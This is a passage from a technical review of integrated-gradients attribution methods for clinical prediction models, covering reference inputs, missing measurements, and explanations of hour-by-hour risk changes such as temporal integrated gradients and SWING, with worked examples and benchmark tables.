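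When a variable was never measured during the stay, Zhang and colleagues enter zero for it. Zero is also the reference value, so the variable receives no attribution. The model may still have lowered its risk estimate because, for example, the absence of a lactate test suggests that clinicians saw no need for one. Only the indicators of whether each variable was measured could receive credit for this, and their reference must differ from the patient's own pattern.

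Setting all indicators to zero in the reference would give every test some attribution for having been done, but the starting point would be unrealistic. The reference could instead use each indicator's average frequency in the training data. If 5% of hourly windows have a lactate, the reference indicator is 0.05. The indicator at hour 36 then differs from the reference by 0.95, and the indicator at each empty hour differs by −0.05, so the absence of a test can also receive some attribution. But no patient has an indicator of 0.05, and the network's gradients at such values may mean little.

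A third approach moves from the reference to the patient in two stages and avoids fractional values at its starting point. The path starts at a median patient with routine tests, changes only the indicators until they match the woman's, and then changes only the values. In the invented example, the indicators would share the rise from 0.03 to 0.08 and the values the rise from 0.08 to 0.41, so the reader can see that test-ordering habits account for 0.05 of the total 0.38. The split can depend on which stage comes first, so a careful developer would compute it both ways.

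The division of attribution between a value and its missingness indicator is sometimes arbitrary. Lipton and colleagues point out that a linear model can use an indicator only to learn a substitute value. Suppose a missing pressure is filled in with the median of 78, the weight on pressure is −0.02 per mmHg, and the indicator adds 0.10 to the log-odds. The model then behaves exactly as if the developers had filled in 73 and left out the indicator, so the 0.10 could be attributed to either the value's row or the indicator's row. A recurrent network can also combine the indicators with the course of the measurements, for example by treating a high lactate differently when it is the third in six hours. The two rows then carry different information, and an attribution map that leaves one out is misleading.

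### Average patients, normal patients and real patients

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) uses a black image as the reference for handwritten digits but the average patient for prostate cancer records, arguing that a patient with no information makes little sense. An average patient makes the attributions easy to read as deviations from the population, but it assumes that the population is neutral. The average patient in an ICU database is seriously ill, so a blood pressure that is poor by ordinary standards may be typical there and receive no attribution. The average may also resemble no real patient. For example, if 40% of patients are on a ventilator, the reference has a value of 0.4 for a variable that is otherwise 0 or 1.

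The normal ranges that laboratories print next to results offer a healthier reference. A developer can take the middle of each range, or use the nearest limit, as in the table above, so that every result within the range receives zero. This matches how clinicians read a laboratory sheet, but it assumes that the same values are normal for everybody. A patient with long-standing kidney disease may have had a creatinine of 2.0 for years, and a reference of 1.2 marks it as a risk each time. Using the patient's own earlier values avoids this problem, and researchers do so mainly for scores that change from hour to hour. Normal ranges can also hide a risk. Beta-blockers slow the heart, so a patient in shock who takes them may have a heart rate of 88. The model may have learned that this rate is a bad sign next to a pressure of 62, but its attribution is zero because it is within the normal range.

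*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) avoids choosing a single reference by using many real patients. Its method, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over references drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

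To compute it, the software draws a random patient $x'$ and a random point $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, calculates the expression in brackets and averages over many draws, so it doesn't need a full path for each reference. If the reference pressures are 60, 78 and 90, the patient's pressure of 65 gets attributions of −0.10, +0.26 and +0.50 under the simple linear model. Their average is 0.22, the same as the attribution from a single reference of 76, the mean of the three.

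For a nonlinear model, averaging the attributions from several references can give a different result from using the mean reference. In the earlier example, the score rises one for one with standardised lactate up to 1 and is flat above that, and the patient's lactate is 2. A reference at 0 gives lactate an attribution of 1, and a reference at 3 gives 0 because the score is the same at 2 and 3. Expected gradients averages these to 0.5. The mean of the two references is 1.5, where the score is already flat, so using it as the reference gives lactate an attribution of 0.

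The attributions from expected gradients add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the references. In Zhang and colleagues' data 9% of patients died, so a well-calibrated model's average prediction would be about 0.09. For a woman with a predicted risk of 0.41, the attributions would then add up to 0.32 and explain why her risk is above average. If the test times also come from each sampled patient, the indicators receive attributions too, because most of the sampled patients have no lactate at hour 36.

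Although every sampled reference is a real patient, the path between two patients may pass through records that no patient could have. For example, the midpoint between a young man with a head injury and an old woman with pneumonia has half-taken tests at the hours when only one of them had blood drawn. The result also varies with the sample unless the number of draws is large. For a patient near the middle of the population, contributions from references above and below can cancel, so the attribution may be small even when the effects in both directions are large.

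### A healthy version of the same patient

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that a medical reference should give the model almost no evidence of the disease, be a plausible medical record, and differ from the patient as little as possible. Such a reference is a counterfactual version of the patient without the disease.

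Part of their argument concerns diseases that show up as an absence. They studied manometry, a recording of pressure along the oesophagus. In some patients the normal waves of pressure are missing, so the recording is close to zero where a healthy person's would be high. A zero reference nearly matches the recording in the diseased region, so the region that matters most gets almost no attribution. The same failure occurs in the example of a single cell where the pressure and the reference are both 65.

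Geiger and colleagues generated the healthy versions with two kinds of neural network. The first compresses the recording into a short list of numbers, adjusts them until the classifier labels the result healthy, and expands them back into a recording. The second adds noise to the recording and removes it step by step, guided towards healthy examples. It does not use the classifier being explained. The researchers ran ordinary integrated gradients from the generated reference to the real recording, so the method still satisfies its axioms.

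The comparison used manometry recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, all resized as images, and measured the share of total attribution that fell outside the region marked as diseased. With a zero reference, the shares were 85%, 92% and 65%, respectively. The best counterfactual reference for each dataset lowered them to 72%, 85% and 60%. Expected gradients gave 83%, 92% and 75%. Restricting references to healthy people did not help much. On manometry, the mean of healthy recordings gave 81% and a sample of 50 healthy recordings gave 82%. Most of the gain seems to come from the reference's resemblance to the individual patient, although even in the best maps most of the attribution fell outside the marked region.

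Some of the improvement follows from how the reference is constructed. Wherever the generated reference equals the patient, the distance is zero, so the attribution is zero whatever the model does there. Geiger and colleagues prove this for a perfect counterfactual, and they show that an upper limit on the error grows with the distance from the perfect one. That limits only the worst case, so a closer reference doesn't necessarily give a better map. A more practical worry is that the model uses something other than the disease. If a mortality model relies on the alarm limits that nurses set, and the generator treats those limits as irrelevant and leaves them unchanged, their attribution will be zero. A developer searching for such mistakes would do better with a reference that changes every input.

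Applying the idea to an ICU table would also require deciding whether the healthy version of the patient keeps the same tests. A healthy version of the woman would have a pressure near 80 and a normal lactate, but a doctor who wasn't worried would probably not have ordered a lactate. If the generator keeps the test and changes the result, the map attributes the prediction to her results. If it removes the test, part of the attribution moves to the indicator. Geiger and colleagues worked with complete images, where this question doesn't arise. They also found that an earlier combination of integrated gradients and counterfactuals, which Duell, Seisenberger and Fan had proposed for tabular medical records, did worse than their own references on all three datasets.

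Zero is also a poor reference for waveforms, which must be aligned in time as well. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity hundreds of times per second, and no living patient produces a flat line at zero. Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, therefore use a resting ECG as the reference for a model that recognises physical activity. A resting heartbeat that starts at a different moment from the patient's would create differences at every sample, so they shift the resting recording by up to one heartbeat to find the best match. Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, divide the ECG into its named waves and measure how the prediction changes when a wave is absent. They argue that a flat line or noise in its place often dominates the explanation, so they generate a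 plausible wave instead, by default with features drawn from healthy recordings. Their method averages over combinations of waves, as SHAP does, but it also requires choosing a reference. For brain recordings, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) ran integrated gradients with two references, a zero signal and random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data but not its patterns over time.

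### Records made of codes and events

Many models of health records read a sequence of codes, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, instead of a table. The network turns each code into a list of numbers called an embedding, and integrated gradients follows a path from a reference embedding to the real one. Adding up the attributions for the numbers in a code's embedding gives the attribution for that code. Codes have no median that could serve as the reference, so the developers have to decide which embedding represents the absence of information.

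Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, use an embedding of all zeros as the reference. They sort laboratory results into ten bands by percentile and add an embedding for the band to the embedding for the test. Since both embeddings are zero in the reference, the attribution combines the effect of having the test with the effect of its result. *BiPETE* (2025), a model of the risk of alcohol and substance use disorder, uses the padding symbol that fills up short records. It keeps the real visit numbers and dates in the reference, so the map attributes the prediction to the codes and not to their timing.

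An all-zero embedding may be far from any embedding that occurs in real records. *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026) instead uses the mean of the input embeddings in the validation data, to keep the points along the path close to typical records. In models of new heart failure and of early death, this reference improved results on two tests that remove or keep the codes ranked as important. The mean embedding averages thousands of codes and doesn't correspond to any one of them, but the network was trained on inputs near it.

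Yeo and colleagues compared two references, one for whether a measurement exists and one for its value. Their transformer models read each measurement in a 48-hour ICU record as an event, whose embedding is the sum of three parts for the variable, the time and the value. The first reference is a zero embedding, their closest approximation to "no event", so a measurement gets credit for having been taken. The second keeps the variable and time parts and replaces the value part with that of the variable's median, so a measurement gets credit for having an unusual value. This is the embedding equivalent of Zhang and colleagues' median patient.

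They chose the median because it scored better when they removed the events that each map ranked highest. This evidence is weaker than it looks because their main test favors a reference that credits values. The test removes an event by replacing its value with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable, so the event itself remains. It therefore doesn't show how strongly the existence of a measurement affected the models.

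### The path from the reference to the patient

Integrated gradients also depends on the inputs between the reference and the patient. At each point on the straight path, every cell has moved the same fraction of the way from its reference value to the patient's value. The woman's pressure is 16 mmHg below the median of 78 at hour 36 and 4 mmHg above it at hour 0. Halfway along the path, it is 8 below and 2 above. Her pressure still falls and her heart rate still rises at the same hours as in her record, so the two changes still coincide.

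Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, see two problems here. First, none of the scaled records breaks a relation over time, for example by having the pressure fall while the lactate stays normal. The gradients therefore describe how the model reacts to a weaker or stronger form of the same illness. Second, the scaled records may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and gradients there may mean little.

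The severity of the second problem depends on the reference. With a reference of 0 mmHg, the halfway patient has a pressure of 31 at hour 36 and 41 at hour 0, which is incompatible with the rest of the record. With the median patient as the reference, the halfway values are 70 and 80, and a mildly ill patient could have both. The early part of the path is still unrealistic, since no real patient has constant vital signs for 48 hours. Under any reference, an input that can only be 0 or 1 takes fractional values along the path if the reference and the patient differ on it.

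Several methods keep the reference but change the path or the spacing of steps along it. Amirahmadi and colleagues keep the straight line and set $\alpha=t^\theta$, where $t$ runs evenly from 0 to 1. With $\theta=2$, the halfway step is only a quarter of the way to the patient, so more steps fall near the reference. For each patient they choose the $\theta$ that concentrates the attributions on the fewest codes. This reduced their measure of spread by 9–18% and hardly changed the results of the removal tests. With exact integration, however, the spacing of steps along a fixed path would not affect the attributions. The gain must come from the limited number of steps or from how the sum weights them, and a shorter list of codes may partly reflect numerical error.

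In *FRInGe* (2026), Martino and Tschiatschek review larger changes to the path. One method first changes the inputs to which the model is least sensitive, and others follow curves through a generative model of realistic data. Their own method replaces the fixed reference input with one found by changing the real input step by step until the model gives all classes equal probability, on the view that such a prediction contains no information. They tested it only on image networks. In a mortality model with two outcomes, equal probability means a risk of 50%, far above the typical patient's. The method allows other target predictions, so a clinical version could aim for the average risk of 9% instead.

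Jang and colleagues respond to both of their objections by leaving parts of the record at their real values while the rest moves. Let $M$ be a grid of the same shape as the record, with 1 for each cell that moves and 0 for each cell that keeps its real value, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication cell by cell. With a reference of zero, the input at point $\alpha$ is $\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x$. The attribution of variable $d$ at time $t$ is

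$$\mathrm{TIMING}_{t,d}(x)=\mathbb{E}_M\left[x_{t,d}\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\alpha(M\odot x)+(1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha\;\middle|\;M_{t,d}=1\right]$$

The condition after the bar means that the average for a cell includes only the grids in which that cell moves. Jang and colleagues fix whole segments rather than single cells chosen at random, because isolated real values scattered over a scaled record would not preserve any recognisable stretch of the patient's course. For their MIMIC-III model, with 32 variables over 48 hours, they draw 50 segments, each covering one variable for 10 to 48 consecutive hours. Segments can overlap, and a rough calculation suggests that about 60% of the cells keep their real values at any one step.

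Running a complete path for each of many random grids would take a lot of computation. Jang and colleagues prove that the averaging and the integration can be done in either order, so the software can draw a new grid at every step along a single path. At each step it scales the record, puts back the real values in the chosen segments, computes the gradients and ignores the gradients for the cells it put back. At the end it divides each cell's total gradient by the number of steps in which the cell was not put back, then multiplies by the cell's value. This takes the same number of gradient calculations as ordinary integrated gradients.

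For the woman with pneumonia, one step might keep her falling pressure and move her lactate most of the way back to normal, while the next keeps the lactate and moves the pressure. The model therefore has to respond to combinations that the straight path never produces. But the fixed segments have artificial edges. If a creatinine of 1.5 fills hours 36 to 47 and a segment fixes only the last ten hours of the record, the creatinine row shows a jump at hour 38 that no blood sample caused. The mixed records are closer to the real one, as Jang and colleagues intend, but these jumps make some of them implausible in a new way. In tests that remove the top-ranked inputs one after another, their method did somewhat better than ordinary integrated gradients.

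When some inputs keep their real values along the path, the attributions may no longer add up to the change in the prediction, so completeness is lost. Take a model that multiplies two inputs, $F=x_1x_2$, with baselines of 0 and real values of 1, and let each input keep its real value half of the time. When both inputs move from 0 to 1, each receives 0.5, as in ordinary integrated gradients. When only $x_1$ moves, $x_2$ stays at 1 and $x_1$ receives the whole rise of 1. Averaged over these two cases, $x_1$ receives 0.75, and by symmetry so does $x_2$. The attributions add up to 1.5, although the prediction rises only from 0 to 1.

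The total can also be too small. Suppose $F$ is the sum of the two inputs, capped at 1, so that either input alone is enough to reach the maximum. Each input receives 0.5 when both move and nothing when the other is fixed, so each averages 0.25 and the total is 0.5. TIMING gives too much credit to inputs that work together and too little to inputs that duplicate each other. This happens because each cell's average covers a different set of starting points, so there is no single reference prediction that determines what the attributions should add up to.

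Jang and colleagues prove that the method keeps the sensitivity axiom and implementation invariance, and they acknowledge that it loses completeness. A clinician can still use the map to see which cells matter most and in which direction. But an attribution of 0.07 for lactate is no longer a share of a known total, and a developer can't detect that there were too few steps by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in the prediction. The method also leaves the choice of reference open, and a cell whose value equals the reference still receives zero attribution. Jang and colleagues fill all missing entries in the MIMIC-III data with one constant. If that constant is zero, the same value as the reference, every missing entry receives zero attribution.

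## Explaining risk scores that are updated hour by hour

A model that updates its score during a stay makes a new prediction at every time step, and integrated gradients produces a separate attribution map for each prediction. A map for the circulatory failure model of Yadav and Subbian has 465,696 cells, so the 2,016 maps for a seven-day stay contain about 939 million attributions for each outcome class. About half must be zero because a prediction cannot depend on later measurements, but the remaining 470 million are still far more than anyone can read.

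Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to a small transformer with 28,600 parameters to see how the attribution maps change from one prediction to the next. The model reached an AUROC of 0.97 and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.68, well above their larger standard transformer. They chose two patients with complete seven-day records and more than one period of circulatory failure, and compared the maps for two neighbouring steps in each record. One patient's steps were about 17 hours into the record, and the other's were on the fourth day.

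In both patients, the two integrated gradients maps looked very different despite being only five minutes apart. In each map, the current step also had the highest attributions and earlier hours had almost none, so the map revealed little about the lead-up to circulatory failure. The same was true of DeepLIFT and the SHAP variants. Yadav and Subbian consider both results failures of the methods, because a patient already in circulatory failure should not change much in five minutes. They also see no clear way to combine the maps from a patient's stay, for example by averaging them or merging them over a rolling window.

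This evidence comes from only two patients, so it can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Yadav and Subbian compared the heatmaps by eye and did not measure how much they differed or relate the difference to the change in predicted risk. The four steps they chose also all fall within a failure, although the task is to predict failure within 12 hours for patients who are not already in failure. If training skipped such steps, as the task definition implies, the model was never trained on what to output there, and its gradients may be erratic for that reason alone.

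The map can also change while the patient is stable. Suppose a model's score depends only on the current blood pressure and rises by 0.02 for every mmHg below 78. At a steady pressure of 62, the only non-zero cell in the map for step 199 is an attribution of 0.32 in column 199. In the map for step 200, it is the same attribution in column 200. The maps share no non-zero cells, yet both explain the model exactly, and the reason for the score has not changed. Aligning them by time before each prediction, instead of by clock time, would make them identical.

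Carrying values forward makes models more likely to behave like this one, because the latest column then contains the most recent value of every variable. A more informative test would line up the maps this way for many patients and check whether they differ more when the score changes more. Yadav and Subbian prefer methods that learn a mask over the record, but the training objective of those methods rewards smoothness, which partly explains why their maps are smooth.

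Another puzzle is that some of Yadav and Subbian's occlusion maps give importance to measurements taken after the prediction. They built their model to ignore later columns, so occlusion should give those columns exactly zero. They treat the result as a weakness of the methods, but either some later information reached the model or the software attributed a different output from the intended one. Either error would cast doubt on the other maps too.

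Integrated gradients is linear, so averaging the maps for six hours of predictions gives the map for the average score over those hours, provided that all the maps use the same reference input. This average map shows why the risk was high during that period. Similarly, subtracting one map from another explains the difference between two scores, which is often what a clinician wants to know.

### Why the risk changed

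A sepsis risk of 50% is good news if it was 90% an hour ago and alarming if it was 10%. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) use this comparison in *Delta-XAI*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, to argue that explanations should address changes in a prediction. They also give the example of a patient whose risk rises from 10% to 90% and then falls to 70%. An attribution map for the last prediction would mostly show what makes the risk high, since 70% is still high. A doctor would learn little from it about why the patient is recovering.

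In another invented case, the predicted risk goes from 10% to 80% to 85%, with no new measurement between the last two predictions. A method that favours the current step would attribute the last rise to the carried-forward values in the last column, although that rise is a delayed effect of earlier measurements.

In 2019, Hardt and colleagues asked how to explain alerts about patients whose risk of death had risen since the doctor's last visit. Their simplest method was to explain the current score and discard all attributions to results from before that visit. The remaining attributions still explain the level of the risk, not its rise, so a heart rate that was 118 before the visit and is 118 now can have the largest attribution.

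Hardt and colleagues also tried attributing each change in the score to the result that had just arrived. Their network processes one result at a time, so if the score goes from 0.20 to 0.26 when a lactate result enters, lactate gets 0.06. These attributions add up exactly to the total change, and later results never alter earlier attributions. But they depend on the order in which results arrive. If the model responds only when high lactate and low blood pressure occur together, whichever result arrives last is assigned the whole change. Scores also fluctuate from one result to the next. The researchers reduced this by adding a penalty for changes in the score to the training objective, so the method explains a different model from the one they would otherwise have trained.

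### Temporal integrated gradients

Hardt and colleagues' main method, temporal integrated gradients, keeps the formula of integrated gradients but changes the reference input. The reference is the same patient as if nothing had changed since the doctor's last visit, rather than a median patient. Results from before the visit keep their real values, and each later result is replaced by the last value of the same variable known at the time of the visit.

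In their example, a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 pm, 100.2 at 2 pm and 100.9 at 3 pm, and the doctor last visited at 1:30 pm. The reference repeats the last reading before that visit, so it is 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. Only the last two readings differ from it, by 0.1 and 0.8 degrees, so only they can receive a nonzero attribution.

The path between the two records can cross a threshold. Suppose the score depends on the latest temperature, stays flat up to the fever threshold of 100.4°F, and rises by 1 for each degree above it. If the latest temperature goes from 100.1°F to 100.9°F, only the last 0.5 degrees raise the score, so the latest temperature's attribution is 0.5.

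The reference keeps the real pattern of measurements. If the record has a temperature at noon, then two other tests, then a temperature at 1 pm, the reference has the same sequence. The decision to order a test therefore gets no attribution, as with Zhang and colleagues' median patient.

The attributions still satisfy completeness, but they don't add up to the rise in risk that triggered the alert. Suppose the doctor last saw the woman with pneumonia at hour 30, when her predicted risk was 0.12, and her risk at hour 36 is 0.35. The reference for hour 36 has a pressure of 70 instead of 62, a heart rate of 97 instead of 112, and a creatinine of 1.1 instead of 1.5. If the model gives this reference a risk of 0.17, the attributions add up to 0.18. The map leaves out the other 0.05 of the rise, which comes from the passage of time, the delayed influence of earlier results, and the fact that someone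 ordered a lactate and an extra creatinine.

Her lactate of 3.9 is hard to attribute because it is her first. The method uses an earlier value as the reference, and Hardt and colleagues do not describe what to do when there is none. A developer could use the typical value of 1.5, but that attribution would compare her with other patients, while the rest compare her with herself. The method can also miss a danger that persists. If her pressure stayed at 62 for the next 12 hours and the model raised the risk because the low pressure had lasted so long, every new reading would equal its reference and receive an attribution of zero.

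Comparing the patient with her own past also has advantages. A creatinine that has been high for years gets no attribution, while a rise from 0.8 to 1.2 gets some even though 1.2 is close to normal. The method ranked first among those tested in both of the researchers' own evaluations, one with clinicians as raters and one on kidney injury.

Hardt and colleagues also worked out what it does in a simple recurrent model, where the hidden state follows $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$ and the risk is half the squared length of the state. Let $b$ be the reference and $\hat x$ the real record. The average gradient for the input at time $t$ is then

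$$\left(\frac{h_{t_1}[b]+h_{t_1}[\hat x]}{2}\right)^{\top}A^{\,t_1-t}B$$

where $h_{t_1}[b]$ and $h_{t_1}[\hat x]$ are the final states for the two records. This is the midpoint between the gradient for the reference and the gradient for the patient. For a state with a single number, $A=0.9$ and $B=1$, suppose the final state is 2 for the reference and 3 for the patient. The average gradient is 2.5 for the latest result and 2.5 × 0.81 = 2.03 for a result two steps earlier. The factor $A^{t_1-t}$ is the same as in an ordinary gradient, so averaging along the path does not remove a recurrent model's bias towards recent or very old inputs.

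Their system also used separate networks for alerts and explanations. The explanation network took only about 40 laboratory values and vital signs as inputs. They left out drugs because a drug can be associated with high risk even as it lowers that risk, as with norepinephrine given to patients in shock. The attributions therefore describe the explanation network, whose scores may have depended on different factors from the alert network's scores.

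### A different method with the same name

Yadav and Subbian's 14 methods include one called temporal integrated gradients, but it is not the method of Hardt and colleagues. They took it from a software library described in Enguehard's *Time Interpret* (2023), which presents the method as new and does not cite Hardt and colleagues' 2019 paper. For each time $t$, the library's method cuts off the record at $t$, keeps all earlier columns at their real values, and moves only the last column from the reference to the real value.

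The table shows the two references for the 3 pm score in the temperature example, if the typical temperature is 98.6°F.

| Time | Measured | Reference of Hardt and colleagues | Reference in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 1 pm | 100.1 | 100.1 | 100.1 |
| 2 pm | 100.2 | 100.1 | 100.2 |
| 3 pm | 100.9 | 100.1 | 98.6 |

*Source code for tint.attr.temporal_ig*, from the Time Interpret library, sets the reference to zero unless the user supplies another, and its method does not use the time of the doctor's last visit. Zero is a typical value only if the developers standardised the data. If a patient has had a steady fever of 101°F all day, the reference of Hardt and colleagues gives the latest reading an attribution of zero because nothing has changed, while the library's default reference gives the fever an attribution of 0.6 at every hour.

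For each prediction, the library by default keeps only the attributions for the last column. Each column of the final map comes from a different prediction, so the map's total doesn't correspond to any single score. The attributions within a column add up to the score at that time minus the score the model would have given if the latest values had been typical.

With five-minute data, this reference can also be implausible and produce small attributions. For a woman whose pressure has been 62 for hours, the reference jumps to 78 for the last five minutes. Suppose a model averages the pressure over the past hour, which is 12 columns, and adds 0.02 to the score for each mmHg the average is below 78. Her low pressure adds 0.32 to her score, but the library's method attributes only 0.027 to it, all in the last column. This may partly explain why Yadav and Subbian found that the method's attributions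 were similar across the whole stay and concentrated on one or two variables. They did not test the 2019 method, so their criticism does not apply to it.

### New, delayed and dropped inputs

Many models read a fixed-length window that moves forward with time. To explain how the prediction changes between two windows, Kim and colleagues define a new model. It takes all the columns from the start of the earlier window to the end of the later one, and returns the original model's prediction for the later window minus its prediction for the earlier one. Any method that can explain a single prediction can then explain the change. Kim and colleagues applied this idea to 14 existing methods.

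For integrated gradients, there is a shortcut. If both maps use the same fixed reference, the change in the prediction is the difference between the totals of the two maps, because the reference's own prediction cancels out. Kim and colleagues sort this difference into three parts. Let $\varphi_t^{T}$ be the sum of the attributions in column $t$ of the map for the prediction at time $T$:

$$f_{T_2}-f_{T_1}=\sum_{\text{new }t}\varphi_t^{T_2}+\sum_{\text{shared }t}\left(\varphi_t^{T_2}-\varphi_t^{T_1}\right)-\sum_{\text{dropped }t}\varphi_t^{T_1}$$

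New columns appear only in the later window, and dropped columns only in the earlier one. The middle sum covers columns in both windows whose influence has changed, which the researchers call a delayed effect.

For example, a model might score the woman with pneumonia from a window of three six-hourly columns. Each mmHg by which her blood pressure is below 78 adds 0.05 to the log-odds if the reading is in the latest column, 0.03 if it is in the one before and 0.01 if it is in the oldest.

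| Hour | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure (mmHg) | 74 | 70 | 62 | 64 | |
| Map for the score at hour 36 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.80 | | 1.08 |
| Map for the score at hour 42 | | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 1.26 |
| Difference | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.32 | +0.70 | +0.18 |

The differences add up to the rise of 0.18, but they are hard to interpret. The pressure improved slightly, from 62 to 64, yet the new reading gets +0.70 and the lower reading at hour 36 gets −0.32. Most of this is because the window moved, so the reading at hour 36 was the latest one in the first map and the previous one in the second.

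Subtracting one attribution map from another is valid only for linear attribution methods. Kim and colleagues tested subtraction with Dynamask, which learns a mask over the record. They compared the subtracted maps with maps computed directly for a new model that returns the difference between the two predictions. The subtracted maps scored 0.14 and the direct maps 11.72 on cumulative prediction difference, which sums the changes in the prediction as the top-ranked inputs are removed one after another.

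The meaning of an attribution's sign depends on which outcome is being explained. By default, Kim and colleagues explain the outcome whose probability rose the most. In a model with two outcomes, this means they explain a fall in the risk of death as a rise in the probability of survival. A positive attribution then marks an input that moved the prediction towards survival.

### SWING

Kim and colleagues designed Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING), which uses the patient's own recent past as the reference. Unlike a median patient, this reference is a real record. For a prediction at hour 36 with hourly steps, the reference is the window that ended at hour 35, so each cell starts from the value one hour earlier in the same row.

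With this change of reference, the maps for the two predictions start from different windows, so subtracting one from the other no longer gives the change in risk. In the blood pressure example, where a step is six hours, the scores for the windows ending at hours 30, 36 and 42 are 0.53, 1.08 and 1.26. A map from the preceding window to the current one adds up to 0.55 for hour 36 and 0.18 for hour 42. Subtracting the first total from the second gives −0.37, although the score rose by 0.18 from hour 36 to hour 42.

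SWING solves this by using both starting windows for both predictions and averaging the results. For neighbouring steps, one of the four paths begins and ends at the same window and contributes nothing. Writing $W_{30}$, $W_{36}$ and $W_{42}$ for the three windows, the attributions are

$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{IG}(W_{30}\to W_{36}\to W_{42})+\mathrm{IG}(W_{36}\to W_{42})\Big]-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{IG}(W_{30}\to W_{36})$$

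The totals combine to ½ × (0.73 + 0.18) − ½ × 0.55 = 0.18, the actual change. The starting windows cancel in the same way for any model and any gap, so the attributions always add up to the change in the prediction, apart from numerical integration error.

Before subtracting, the software has to match the cells by clock time, because the latest column is hour 36 in $W_{36}$ but hour 42 in $W_{42}$. Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), who programmed SWING for monitoring data centres, describe this step in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI* and note that subtracting the arrays directly would mix different observation times. After matching, the pressure readings at hours 36 and 42 each receive +0.10, and those at hours 24 and 30 receive −0.015 and −0.005. These values are easier to interpret than the +0.70 and −0.32 from the fixed reference. The low pressure at hour 36 still raises the score six hours later,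 and the latest reading, although slightly better than the one before, is far below the 70 of hour 30.

The first path in the formula passes through $W_{36}$ instead of running straight from $W_{30}$ to $W_{42}$. For a gap of 24 hours, the longest path passes through 24 real windows on the way. Between two neighbouring windows, SWING moves in a straight line, so halfway between hours 35 and 36 every cell is the average of two consecutive values. To allow for the bends, SWING uses a more general form of integrated gradients. If $\gamma(\alpha)$ is the input at point $\alpha$ on the path, the attribution of variable $d$ at time $t$ is

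$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial X_{t,d}}\;\frac{\partial \gamma_{t,d}(\alpha)}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The second factor is the rate at which the cell's value changes along the path. On a straight path, this rate is constant and equals the cell's difference from the reference. The attributions of all cells still sum to the prediction at the end of the path minus the prediction at the start, by the same chain-rule argument that gives ordinary integrated gradients its completeness.

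A straight path always gives zero attribution to a cell whose value equals its reference value, but a bent path may not. A heart rate can rise from 90 to 110 and return to 90, and the attributions from the two movements need not cancel if other variables changed in the meantime. Intermediate points can also be unrealistic. For example, the yes-or-no inputs for each level of a coma scale take fractional values whenever the patient's level changes between windows.

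Kim and colleagues prove that SWING keeps implementation invariance. They also show that reversing the direction of time reverses the signs of the attributions, so the attributions for a fall in risk from 90% to 70% are the negatives of those for a rise from 70% to 90%.

### Results on clinical data

Kim and colleagues tested SWING on two hospital tasks with an LSTM that reads the last 48 hours. The tasks were predicting death within 24 hours on MIMIC-III and predicting sepsis within 12 hours on data from a 2019 public challenge with nearly 40,000 ICU stays. About 2.5% of the windows were positive in each task. They explained the change in the prediction between neighbouring hours, ranked the cells by the size of their attributions, and removed 50 cells one at a time. A larger cumulative prediction difference was better when they removed the highest-ranked cells, and a smaller one was better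 when they removed the lowest-ranked cells. They multiplied all values by 1,000.

| Method | Death: top 50 removed | Death: bottom 50 removed | Sepsis: top 50 removed | Sepsis: bottom 50 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.4 | 33.6 | 2.68 | 3.19 |
| DeepLIFT | 13.6 | 36.0 | 2.72 | 3.06 |
| TIMING | 15.0 | 31.2 | 2.73 | 3.12 |
| WinIT | 19.6 | 29.2 | 1.86 | 3.88 |
| SWING | 23.9 | 17.8 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

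WinIT measures how past observations affect later predictions. SWING did best in all four columns, with its largest lead on predicting death. The numbers are small because most risks barely change within an hour. A value of 23.9 means that the prediction moved by a total of about 0.024 over 50 removals. In the cases that matter most for alerts, where the predicted probability changed by at least 0.1, the values were 281 for integrated gradients, 341 for WinIT and 397 for SWING. SWING also led with the other two architectures that the researchers tried, a convolutional network and a transformer.

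It did not score highest in every comparison. When the researchers first averaged each cell's attributions over neighbouring predictions, WinIT moved the death predictions more than it did (24.9 against 22.3), and ordinary integrated gradients moved the sepsis predictions slightly more (3.00 against 2.81). For predicting death, the results also changed with the length of the gap between the two predictions.

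| Gap | Top 50 removed: integrated gradients | TIMING | SWING | Bottom 50 removed: integrated gradients | TIMING | SWING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 13.4 | 15.0 | 23.9 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 17.8 |
| 6 hours | 44.2 | 52.8 | 51.5 | 91.7 | 87.9 | 61.9 |
| 24 hours | 45.8 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 103.5 | 97.9 | 60.3 |

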